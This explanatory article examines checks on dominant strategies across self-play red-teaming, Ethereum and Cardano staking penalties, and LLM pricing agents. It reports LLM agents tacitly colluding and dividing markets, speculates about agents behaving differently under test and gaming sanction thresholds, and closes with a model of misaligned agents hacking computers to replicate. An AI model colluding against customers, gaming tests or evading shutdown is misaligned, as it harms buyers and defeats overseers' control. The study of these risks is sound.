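In recent experiments with language models, attackers varied more than the agents they attacked. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* trained a model to write prompts that make another model break its safety rules. The 2025 study reports that an attacker trained alone collapsed onto one dominant tactic, but when attacker and defender learned together, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of the roughly 250 attacks sampled.

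The defender probably acted as a density-dependent check on the attacks. It meets the most common tactic most often and so has the most chances to learn to resist it, which makes rarer tactics more rewarding. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a related result, that training an attacker against several defenders made its attacks more diverse. Later attackers also generally did better against earlier defenders, so the attackers were improving, not just cycling through the same tactics.

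Opponents can also encourage specialisation. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), a population of "teacher" models writes problems for a population of "student" models, and each teacher gets a higher reward when its problem is hard for the student it faces. The populations divided into distinct lineages, and their members specialised. However, every member is the same underlying model with a small set of adjustments, so they could still share that model's weaknesses.

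*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained a pool of eight language models through contests on mathematics problems. No model dominated, and about 41 percent of contests were draws. The vocabulary of the pool's answers also stayed varied, but this is weak evidence that the models' strategies did.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) aimed to train one strong poker player rather than maintain a diverse population. It used a league of strong opponents to push the agent towards a robust general strategy, and added deliberately flawed ones so that it would also learn to exploit mistakes. The variety among its opponents improved a single agent, much as AlphaStar's exploiters improved the main agents.

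### Whether the leader can repair its weaknesses

Opponents trained to beat the leader tend to produce a robust generalist when the leader learns from its defeats. They can preserve several strategies if each strategy has a weakness that cannot be removed without creating another, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always plays rock cannot stop losing to paper unless it sometimes plays something else, whereas a bargaining agent that accepts a certain kind of bad offer may need only a small correction.

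The earlier example with strategies A and B shows the effect of such a repair. A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.8 before attacks. Suppose each user of a strategy loses 0.5 times that strategy's share of the population to exploiters, which holds A at 70 percent. A's supplier then studies the attacks and fixes most of the weaknesses, so each user of A loses only 0.15 times A's share. Even if everyone uses A, it now nets 0.85, while the first users of B net at most 0.8, so A takes over.

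A regulator that pays researchers to attack the most popular bargaining agent would have to decide whether to share their findings with the supplier. Sharing them would protect current users but may help the agent drive out its competitors. Withholding them would preserve the check on the agent's spread but leave users exposed to known exploits. If the regulator wants the flaws fixed and a variety of agents to survive, it needs another way to support the alternatives, such as a penalty based on market share.

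One robust agent might be safer than several weak ones, but any weakness the exploiters miss would affect everyone who uses that agent. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players, but Vinyals and colleagues note that the games behind that ranking did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it if they played it repeatedly.

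## Blockchain penalties that grow with concentration

A blockchain is a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep in agreement without a central authority. On Ethereum and Cardano, two large blockchains, people who help maintain the record put up money, called stake, and earn rewards on it. Since 2020, both have had rules that make it costly for too much stake to fail at once or to gather in one place. Because these rules apply to real money, they provide evidence about how owners, not just simulated agents, respond to a check.

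An Ethereum validator is an account that votes on new blocks of transactions and sometimes proposes one. Each validator requires a deposit of at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and one owner can run thousands of them. A validator needs two programs, called clients. The consensus client handles voting, and the execution client processes transactions. Several independent teams write their own clients to the same specification, much as different companies make web browsers.

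A client is comparable to a strategy because a bug in it can affect everyone who uses it. A block becomes final (practically irreversible) when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for it. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, a bug in a client with more than a third of the network could stop blocks from becoming final, and a bug in one with more than two thirds could make an invalid chain final.

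### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Ethereum imposes its heaviest fines, known as slashing, on validators that contradict themselves, for example by proposing two different blocks for the same position. This could be part of an attack, but according to eth2book.info's *Slashing*, nearly all cases so far have come from owners who accidentally ran the same validator on two machines.

A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its balance. Over the next 36 days it also loses about 0.05 ETH for missed duties, by the estimate in Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. Halfway through that period comes the correlation penalty:

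min(B, 3SB/T)

The penalty is 3 × B × S/T, where B is the validator's balance, S is the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its fault, and T is all the stake on Ethereum. With 40 million ETH staked, the penalty for an isolated fault by a 32 ETH validator is 3 × 32 × 32/40,000,000, or about 0.00008 ETH. If validators holding a third of the stake commit the fault together, the penalty for each 32 ETH validator is 3 × 32 × 1/3 = 32 ETH, its whole deposit.

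| Stake slashed in the same period | Correlation penalty | Total loss on 32 ETH |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 0.00008 ETH | 0.06 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH | 1.0 ETH |
| 5% | 4.8 ETH | 4.9 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH | 9.7 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

A fault shared by a third of the stake therefore costs each validator about 550 times as much as an isolated one. Based on figures in Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, the ratio was about 30 before a 2025 upgrade cut the immediate fine from 1 ETH to about 0.008 ETH.

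This gives owners a reason to avoid popular clients. Suppose every client has a 1 percent chance per year of a bug that gets all its users slashed. The expected yearly loss is 0.3 percent of the deposit for users of a client with a tenth of the stake, and 1 percent for users of a client with a third. Validators earn about 3 percent a year, so the difference could be worth switching for.

But the penalty stops rising at one third of the stake, so it gives users of a client with 90 percent no more reason to leave than users of one with 40 percent. Owners also pay nothing until a mass fault happens, so those who copy high earners would not notice the penalty before then.

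### Did the penalty change which clients people use?

The correlation penalty reached its present strength in 2022, yet in January 2024 an estimated 84 percent of validators still used one execution client, Geth. By October 2025, Geth's share had fallen to 41 percent and its competitor Nethermind had 38 percent, according to *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's official website. stake.fish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* gives Geth about 50 percent and Nethermind 25. The sources may count clients differently, but both show a large decline in Geth's share.

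Public pressure probably explains more of this decline than the penalty does. In January 2024, a bug in Nethermind took about 8 percent of validators offline for up to four hours. Users then began asking what would happen if Geth failed instead, and Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, started looking for ways to reduce the risk, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug* reports that 6 percent of node operators switched execution client within a week.

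The outage had cost Nethermind's users money, so owners who copied higher earners would have moved towards Geth. Fear of future penalties may still have contributed, since a failure of Geth could have cost its users far more.

The leading consensus client, Lighthouse, gained share during 2025, and the penalty did not keep it below a third. In *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, Data Always (2025) tracked client use through requests to one service that supplies validators with blocks. Between January and December 2025, the share of blocks whose proposers used only Lighthouse rose from 26 to 39 percent, while the share for Prysm alone fell from 28 to 15 percent. In October, *Client diversity* still described Lighthouse as quite close to Prysm, which had about 31 percent, but in December Prysm's developers warned that Lighthouse might have more than 56 percent.

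#### What client bugs showed

On December 4, 2025, a bug overwhelmed nearly all computers running the Prysm client. Voting participation fell as low as 75 percent, and validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards. Blocks still became final because validators running other clients kept voting, which is the intended benefit of client diversity. Data Always found no meaningful increase in Lighthouse use over the following twelve days, so the outage does not explain Lighthouse's growth.

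An earlier failure was worse, although Prysm had only about a third of the network. In May 2023, blocks twice briefly stopped becoming final, and participation fell as low as 30.7 percent. Prysm and another client, Teku, were written separately but shared a weakness. Both needed a lot of computation to check each outdated vote, and these votes overloaded them. Lighthouse discarded the votes and kept running.

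### Buterin's proposal for ordinary failures

The validators in these outages missed votes but did not contradict themselves, so the correlation penalty did not apply. Another rule, the inactivity leak, takes growing amounts from absent validators once blocks stop being finalized. When less than a third of the stake is offline, a validator loses the same amount whether it misses a vote alone or along with thousands of others.

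Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed changing this in *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* (2024). He first checked whether validators run by the same operator tend to fail together. In brief lapses, they did so about 1.8 times as often as randomly chosen validators with similar failure rates. In longer outages, they did so only about 7 percent more often.

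Buterin suggested dividing the number of missed votes in each 12-second slot by the average for the previous 32 slots, and multiplying the penalty by the result, up to 4. If 20 validators usually miss a vote and 60 miss this one, each of the 60 pays three times the normal penalty. A large operator whose validators all share an internet connection would raise its own penalty if the connection failed, while someone with one validator would barely affect the multiplier.

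The rule had a modest effect when Buterin applied it to past data. Under a simple rule similar to the current one, the average penalty for operators with 10 to 300 validators was 1.42 times that of the largest operators, compared with 1.40 times under the proposal. With a stricter deadline for votes, the proposal lowered the ratio from 1.17 to 1.10.

#### A stronger version

Together with Buterin, dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, developed the idea into a formal draft. They have since revised it, but Ethereum has not adopted it. The current version multiplies the main part of the penalty for a missed vote by

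min(1 + 765e, 256)

where e is how far the share of stake offline exceeds its recent average. A sudden outage of 1 percent of the stake gives a multiplier of about 9, and one of 10 percent gives about 78. The maximum applies from one third upwards. The average has a half-life of about six days, so the multiplier falls if the outage continues.

In the 10 percent case, a validator that stayed offline for a day would lose about 3.6 weeks of rewards, compared with about one day of rewards for an isolated failure. dapplion and colleagues applied both versions of the rule to four past incidents to see how the penalties would have differed.

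| Incident | Most stake offline | Penalty under the earlier draft, relative to current rules | Penalty under the revised draft, relative to current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of finality, May 2023 | 69% | 1.16 times | 79 times |
| Besu bug, January 2024 | 12.4% | 1.04 times | 3.4 times |
| Nethermind bug, January 2024 | 18.8% | 1.01 times | 14 times |
| Prysm bug, December 2025 | 29.8% | 1.01 times | 45 times |

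The earlier draft would have changed almost nothing, because its formula limited the total extra penalty for an outage however many validators failed.

The stronger rule would also penalize validators whose failures coincided with a larger outage but had a different cause. A validator that was offline for six hours while 40 percent of the stake was down would lose about three weeks of rewards. In the discussion of Buterin's post, one participant pointed out that validators in Latin America and Africa already miss votes regularly, and that penalties for failing together could discourage people from running them there.

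The draft destroys the fines instead of sharing them among the validators that stayed online. If those validators received the money, they could profit by causing a competitor's outage. In the earlier worked example, returning the penalty to the population reduced the cost of the check, but that calculation left out this incentive.

It is also unclear whether stronger penalties would change owners' choices. One commenter argued in reply to Buterin that the inactivity leak is already a massive penalty for failing together and has done little to increase client diversity.

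### Cardano's cap on large pools

Cardano's rule limits size directly. Most holders of its currency, ADA, delegate their stake to a pool, whose operator runs the necessary computers for a fee. A larger pool spreads its fixed costs over more members, so without a limit, a few pools could attract most of the stake. *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018) proposed that a pool's rewards stop growing once it reaches a certain size, to encourage large pools to break up.

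The cap is the total supply of ADA in circulation divided by a target number of pools. *Competition in Crypto Staking* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2026) reports that Cardano raised the target from 150 to 500 in December 2020. With that target, the cap is currently about 77 million ADA. A pool with twice that amount earns the same total as a pool at the cap, so its members receive about half as much each and have a reason to leave.

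Stake can move to another pool with the same operator. *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* (Henin, 2026) covers pools large enough to produce blocks reliably. In April 2026, 83 identified operators ran 449 of these pools and controlled 76.7 percent of the stake across all pools of that size. At least 71 of the 83 ran several pools, and Coinbase had 41.

The 48 largest operators held an average of about 303 million ADA, four times the cap. If such an operator kept everything in one pool, the pool's members would earn about a quarter of the normal return. Spreading the stake over four pools restores the full return without reducing the operator's total share.

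Splitting has become more common. Henin (2026), in *The four game player populations of Cardano's reward pipeline*, counts 23 multi-pool operators in August 2020 and 85 in April 2026. Their share of the stake rose from 65 to about 76 percent, while the number of independent single-pool operators fell from a peak of 555 in 2021 to 291. Some operators, especially exchanges, would have grown large anyway, and the stake might have become even more concentrated without the cap. But the cap limited only the size of pools, so operators could keep growing by adding more of them.

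#### Why the bonus for pledging failed

Cardano's designers expected some splitting and added a bonus for operators who commit, or pledge, their own ADA to a pool. An operator who splits a pool has to divide the pledge, which reduces the bonus.

This worked in simulations reported in *Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano’s Rewards Scheme* (2022), from the University of Edinburgh's Blockchain Technology Lab. With 1,000 stakeholders, a target of ten pools and the bonus at Cardano's actual setting, ten different stakeholders ended up running the ten pools. When the bonus setting was one hundredth as high, one operator controlled five of them.

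The real bonus is too small to deter large operators. By Henin's figures, a full pool with no pledge earns about 2.3 percent a year on its stake. The bonus adds at most 0.68 percentage points, and only if the operator owns all the ADA in the pool. Of the 48 largest operators, 42 pledge less than 2 percent of the stake they manage. Ten of these are exchanges or institutional services that manage customers' money and cannot pledge it.

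Delegators do not enforce the rule either. Liu and colleagues found no systematic response from delegators when operators changed their pledges, even though pledges affect returns. The simulation assumed that operators pledged their own stake and delegators sought the highest returns, which may explain why it predicted so little splitting.

### How splitting defeats a penalty on labels

In the earlier example, strategy A earns a = 1.0, strategy B earns b = 0.8, and each pays a penalty of k = 0.5 times its share. A settles at 70 percent. Now suppose A's supplier sells it under n different labels, each with a share y, and the enforcer penalises each label separately. B's share is 1 − ny, and the shares stop moving when

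a − ky = b − k(1 − ny)

Solving for A's total share gives

ny = n/(n + 1) × (1 + (a − b)/k)

These numbers make the last bracket 1.4. With one label, A gets 70 percent, as before. With two, it gets 2/3 × 1.4, or about 93 percent. With three, the formula would give it 105 percent, which is impossible, so B disappears.

Splitting also makes the population look more diverse. The table measures diversity by the effective number of strategies, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It equals 2 for two strategies with equal shares.

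| Labels for A | A's total share | B's share | Effective number, counting labels | Effective number, counting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 93% | 7% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

B survives only if k is greater than n(a − b), so the penalty has to grow in proportion to the number of labels. Raising k to 1.0 would protect B against three labels but not five. If a new label costs almost nothing, the supplier can always add more. On Cardano, registering another pool requires a refundable deposit of about 500 ADA, which is trivial for an operator managing hundreds of millions.

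### Remedies for splitting

#### Verified identity

An enforcer could require suppliers to prove who they are, then add up each supplier's shares across all its labels. If the checks worked, A would return to 70 percent. But public ownership records on Cardano reveal only 4 of the 85 multi-pool operators. Henin identified the rest from other clues, such as pool names and shared servers, and considers the count a lower bound.

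Verification therefore needs an authority that can demand documents and investigate hidden ownership. This costs money, reduces privacy and may exclude small suppliers. It also checks who owns the agents, not which strategies they use. Ten independent suppliers can all pass verification while selling bargaining agents so similar that one exploit works on every agent.

#### Limits tied to something that splitting divides

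Another option is to base the limit on a resource that the supplier cannot duplicate. A proposal for Cardano would keep the existing cap and also let a pool earn rewards on at most 100 times its operator's pledge. An operator with 1 million ADA to pledge could then earn rewards on at most 100 million ADA, however many pools it ran.

Henin (2026) confirms that further splitting would gain nothing under this rule, but estimates that about 84 percent of the stake in productive pools would lose some or all of its rewards. Unless operators pledged more, the average return to delegators would fall from about 2.27 to 0.44 percent a year. The rule would also favour operators with more money of their own. Requiring suppliers of AI agents to post a bond in proportion to their number of users would similarly favour suppliers with more money.

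#### Penalties on correlated behaviour

Ethereum's approach does not require the enforcer to know who owns what. If 4,000 ETH of stake fails together, the penalty is the same whether it belongs to 2 validators or 125. In the worked example, a penalty based on how many agents behave like A would hold A at 70 percent regardless of the number of labels.

Suppliers can still try to make their versions look different. Suppose A has two labels, and tests detect only half of the similarity between them, so each label pays for its own share plus half of the other's. The shares settle when

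1.0 − 0.5 × 1.5y = 0.8 − 0.5(1 − 2y)

which gives y = 0.4. A then holds 80 percent in total, less than the 93 percent it reaches when the enforcer treats the labels as unrelated. Even an imperfect measure of behaviour can therefore preserve some diversity.

Owners can also avoid the penalty by making their systems fail independently, which the rule is partly meant to encourage. Buterin argued that large operators would lose their cost advantage if they had to give each validator its own computer and internet connection. A home operator replied that hardware is a small part of the cost, and that a large company can write its monitoring and maintenance software once and reuse it everywhere. A single owner could then control many technically independent validators, which would make the network safer from a shared bug but not from a bad decision by that owner.

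For AI agents, the enforcer would also have to choose which behaviour to compare. If it waits for real failures, as Ethereum does, some users suffer losses before the penalty applies. Testing agents in advance avoids this, but suppliers could train them to behave differently in tests than in the market.

Agents can also behave alike for good reasons. If the price of steel jumps, sensible purchasing agents will all accept higher offers, and penalising them would discourage a correct response. *EIP-7716* limits a similar problem by exempting validators that vote on time but disagree with the majority about the latest block. A regulator could likewise penalise only a specific shared weakness, such as accepting the same fraudulent invoice, but would then miss other causes of similar behaviour, including collusion between separate agents.

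## Collusion among language-model agents in simulated markets

A check on dominance relies on agents competing, but they can instead collude, coordinating to gain at the expense of customers, rivals or the enforcer. Collusion is tacit when firms keep prices high without any agreement or communication beyond the prices and quantities that everyone can see. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because agents may have failed to find a more profitable price. Economists therefore look for a pattern of reward and punishment, in which each firm keeps its price high because it expects rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price.

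### Two agents that divide two products

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language-model agents run competing firms that could each make two products, say nuts and bolts. Firm 1 makes a bolt for 40 and a nut for 50, while firm 2 makes a bolt for 50 and a nut for 40. If the firms together make Q bolts, each bolt sells for 100 − Q/2, and nuts are priced the same way.

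Under competition, each firm maximises its own profit given what the other produces. For bolts, this means

q₁ = 60 − q₂/2

q₂ = 50 − q₁/2

so firm 1 makes about 46.7 bolts and firm 2 about 26.7. The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If firm 1 makes only bolts and firm 2 only nuts, each sells 60 units at a higher price.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms.

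| | Competition | Market division |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Concentration within each product | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Concentration across both products | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Measured across both products, the divided market looks as diverse as two firms can make it, but every customer faces a monopoly. The firms also follow the same strategy, since each sells only the product it can make cheaply.

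The threat of retaliation can keep this arrangement stable. If firm 2 started selling bolts again, it could earn at most an extra 200 in that round, by selling 20 units. If firm 1 then returned to competition for good, firm 2 would lose 356 in every later round.

Lin and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, always pairing a model with a copy of itself for 50 rounds. Many of the pairs divided the market. In one GPT-4.1 run, concentration reached 1.0 in both products, and customers' gains from trade fell to 73 percent of the competitive level. Some specialisation makes sense when costs differ by 10, but GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when costs differed by only 1. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling agents that making none of a product could be justified.

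### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simpler algorithms can learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Pairs of these algorithms settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while before prices gradually recovered. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it was doubtful that firms would use such algorithms.

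Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of agents to maximise long-run profit, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. When Fish and colleagues reset simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. Their August 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for firms that use different pricing agents.

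Prices can also rise without any threat of punishment. According to an abstract quoted in Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in 2024 that near-monopoly prices arise when one seller uses any no-regret learning rule and the other then optimises its prices against that rule. Hedge, the comparison rule in *The Clone Game*, is a no-regret rule.

### Does mixing models weaken collusion?

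If collusion depends on agents thinking alike, a market with several models should have lower prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each seller's costs were 1.00 per unit, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured collusion as

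(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 |
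| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

A negative figure means that sellers earned less than they would under competition. The GPT sellers earned less mostly because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and they lost customers, so buyers did not benefit from the low profits.

Mixing models made little difference overall. The collusion measure averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that chance could explain. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model average, and that result passed only one of two significance tests after correction for multiple comparisons.

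Which models were selling mattered more than how many there were. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds. Markets with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a high price. But when two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek gained more from this. It charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85, which by the market's demand formula gives each DeepSeek seller about 27 percent more sales than each Gemini seller. A penalty on market share would therefore fall mainly on the cheaper sellers, although Gemini had kept the price up.

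Other differences between agents weaken collusion more reliably. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had no access to its rival's past prices. It was 2 to 8 percent when a Q-learning algorithm replaced one of the agents. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one lowered it only to 21 percent. Keppo and colleagues ran each combination ten times.

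Keppo and colleagues also found that collusion weakened with more sellers. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. These figures probably understate collusion in the larger groups, because they are all measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. If Keppo's market has the same demand as Lee's, as their matching two-seller prices suggest, the competitive price for four sellers is 1.33 and the actual price was about 23 percent above it.

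### Institutional AI: a prohibition compared with sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the two-product market from Lin's study to compare three regimes:

- no governance
- a written prohibition, added to each agent's prompt, on colluding, dividing markets and restricting output
- a public set of monitored rules with sanctions.

Under the third regime, a program checks output and market shares for four warning signs: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, high concentration within a product, and firms specialising in one product. A firm that triggers these tests gets a warning first. If the problem continues, the firm pays a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and can eventually be suspended for several rounds. Firms can earn relief by complying. Every round,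 the agents see their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues justify the sanctions with a simple condition. Collusion doesn't pay if

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the probability of detection and S is the loss from the sanction. In the nuts-and-bolts example, dividing the market adds 356 to each firm's profit. A 35 percent fine on 1,800 is 630, so it deters division if the chance of paying it is above about 56 percent. With a 100 percent fine, a chance of about 20 percent is enough.

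The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each regime, making 90 runs per regime. The main measure was a collusion score from 0 to 4, based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels. For example, a run scored 4, or "severe", if concentration was more than 80 percent above its competitive level. Complete division of the nuts-and-bolts market raises concentration to 86 percent above that level.

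| | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairs, while the prohibition had mixed effects. Without governance, pairs of different models colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

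| Pair | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

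A written instruction had a much larger effect in a pricing game run by Keppo and colleagues. When they told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, leaving almost no profit. The two studies used different markets and wording, and Keppo's test had only five runs. Firms would have little reason to include an instruction that costs them their profit, and a regulator would struggle to verify that they had included it.

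The threat of sanctions alone did not make agents comply. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The results also leave some doubt about how much customers gained. The same two measures, concentration and specialisation, trigger the sanctions and determine the collusion score, so agents could improve their score by making both products while still restricting total output. Lower profits are consistent with more competition, but the fines also reduced them. The notices sent to agents told them to diversify, and no regime tested those notices without the fines.

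#### Do the sanctions grow with dominance?

*Institutional AI* is evidence that sanctions can change the behaviour of language-model agents, but it does not test a density-dependent check. Its sanctions respond to detected breaches, and the rate of the fine rises with repeated violations, not with the firm's market share. High concentration helps to trigger a case, but a firm with 80 percent of the market for a product pays the same rate as a firm with 100 percent if they have the same record.

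In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) came closer to a density-dependent check by regulating only the largest firms. GPT-4 agents ran five firms with initial market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. Without regulation, the four largest firms held back output, and prices rose 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level. The smallest firm produced more than its competitive quantity, and its profit rose to over twice the competitive level.

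Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the agents running the largest one or two firms with a program that always chose the most profitable response to the other firms' last output. When they replaced two firms, prices came close to the competitive level. This rule takes over a dominant firm's decisions instead of charging it more as it grows, and a regulator would need to know the firm's costs and the market's demand to apply it. The experiment had only three runs per condition and never tested the program on the smaller firms, so it does not show that the effect depended on targeting the largest ones.

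### Rivals that stay below the trigger

Firms that share a market evenly can collude without triggering a penalty on dominance. In the nuts-and-bolts example, each firm makes half of all units sold whether the firms compete or collude, so a penalty on overall share would treat both cases the same.

Such a penalty can even protect collusion. In Lee's market, four sellers charging the monopoly price each have a quarter of sales and earn 0.20 a round. If one seller alone cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and, by the demand formula, gets about 75 percent of sales. A fine of 0.15 on any seller with more than 30 percent of sales would reduce its earnings to 0.19, making the price cut unprofitable even before the others retaliate. Sellers that kept colluding would pay no fine.

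Measuring concentration within each product detects complete division of the market, but firms can still divide it partially and stay below the threshold. In *Institutional AI*, a firm can get relief from penalties only if concentration is 0.65 or lower, and a 77 to 23 split meets that condition. If the nuts-and-bolts firms split each product this way and limited its output to 60 units, each would earn about 1,660, keeping roughly 60 percent of the extra profit from complete division. The test for specialisation might catch them, but it also relies on a fixed threshold.

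In experiments, language-model agents have divided markets and kept prices high. They might also learn to coordinate to stay just below the threshold that triggers a dominance check, but this is an inference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues name threshold gaming as a risk that future work should test. Cardano's operators keep their pools below a cap by splitting them, but each operator can do this without help from rivals.

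Random audits are one possible response, because firms can't plan around a threshold if they don't know when or what the enforcer will check. By the deterrence condition, an audit in one round in ten would need a sanction of at least 3,556 to offset the gain of 356, or about two rounds' profit. This assumes the auditor recognises collusion when it occurs.

An auditor could run a copy of an agent in a simulated market, lower a rival's price and see whether the agent retaliates. But late in Lee's runs, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices after only about a fifth of new undercuts, so this test could often miss them. The proof by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also implies that some high prices involve no retaliation. Comparing prices with the competitive level doesn't rely on retaliation, but it requires the auditor to estimate costs and demand.

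### An enforcer that gains from collusion

An enforcer may also be lenient with a leader whose success it profits from, much as piggyback-the-winner viruses spare a thriving host. This risk is also an inference, because none of the market experiments above gave the enforcer a stake in a firm's success. The program in *Institutional AI* applies its rules automatically and earns nothing from the firms.

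The strength of the temptation depends on how the enforcer earns its money. Suppose the owner of an online marketplace also polices the nuts-and-bolts firms. If it takes 10 percent of their sales revenue, it earns 929 a round under competition and 840 under division, so it has a reason to stop them from colluding. If it takes 10 percent of their profits, it earns 289 under competition and 360 under division, so it gains by letting them collude.

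An enforcer that depends on fines for income can also have a reason to keep collusion going. If it always detects market division, it can fine each firm almost 356 a round and the firms will still prefer to divide the market. A larger fine would end both the division and the enforcer's income from it.

An enforcer with a fixed budget, no stake in the firms and no claim on the fines would not face these temptations. Public records make it easier to check that an enforcer follows its own rules. The system in *Institutional AI* logs every sanction it imposes or blocks, including 244 suspension requests it refused because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for long enough. A second enforcer, paid separately, could recheck a random sample of these decisions. Neither the log nor the second check would help if the people who wrote the rules had set the thresholds to suit the leader, so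 those people also need to be independent of the leader.

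## Where the comparison with ecology breaks down

Ecological models describe how whole populations grow, compete and collapse, which tests of a single agent cannot reveal. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing the risk from AI with three indicators derived from theoretical ecology's models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the limits of the analysis.

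Ecology's measurements are safer to apply to AI agents than its remedies. An analyst can test whether a strategy spreads when rare without assuming that AI agents resemble organisms. But a penalty on common strategies, modelled on starfish predation or viral infection, relies on features of ecosystems that AI agents may lack.

### Agents that gain from numbers

In the example with strategies A and B, A's advantage before penalties did not depend on how many agents used it. But many animals do better in groups. In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Ecologists now call growth that improves with population size the Allee effect. In its strong form, a population shrinks unless it is above a certain size.

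Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. All N agents work together on one attempt at a time:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the average length of an attempt and p(N) is the probability that it succeeds. A success adds κ new agents per existing agent, and a fraction μ of the agents disappear during each attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows if κp(N) is greater than μ. For the probability of success, Crawley and Tanaka use

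p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures the gain from collaboration.

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, and β is 0.035, so doubling the group lowers its chance of failure by about 2.4 percent. If the agents need a 20 percent success rate to replace their losses, a population below about 463 shrinks and a larger one grows without limit. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a population dying out.

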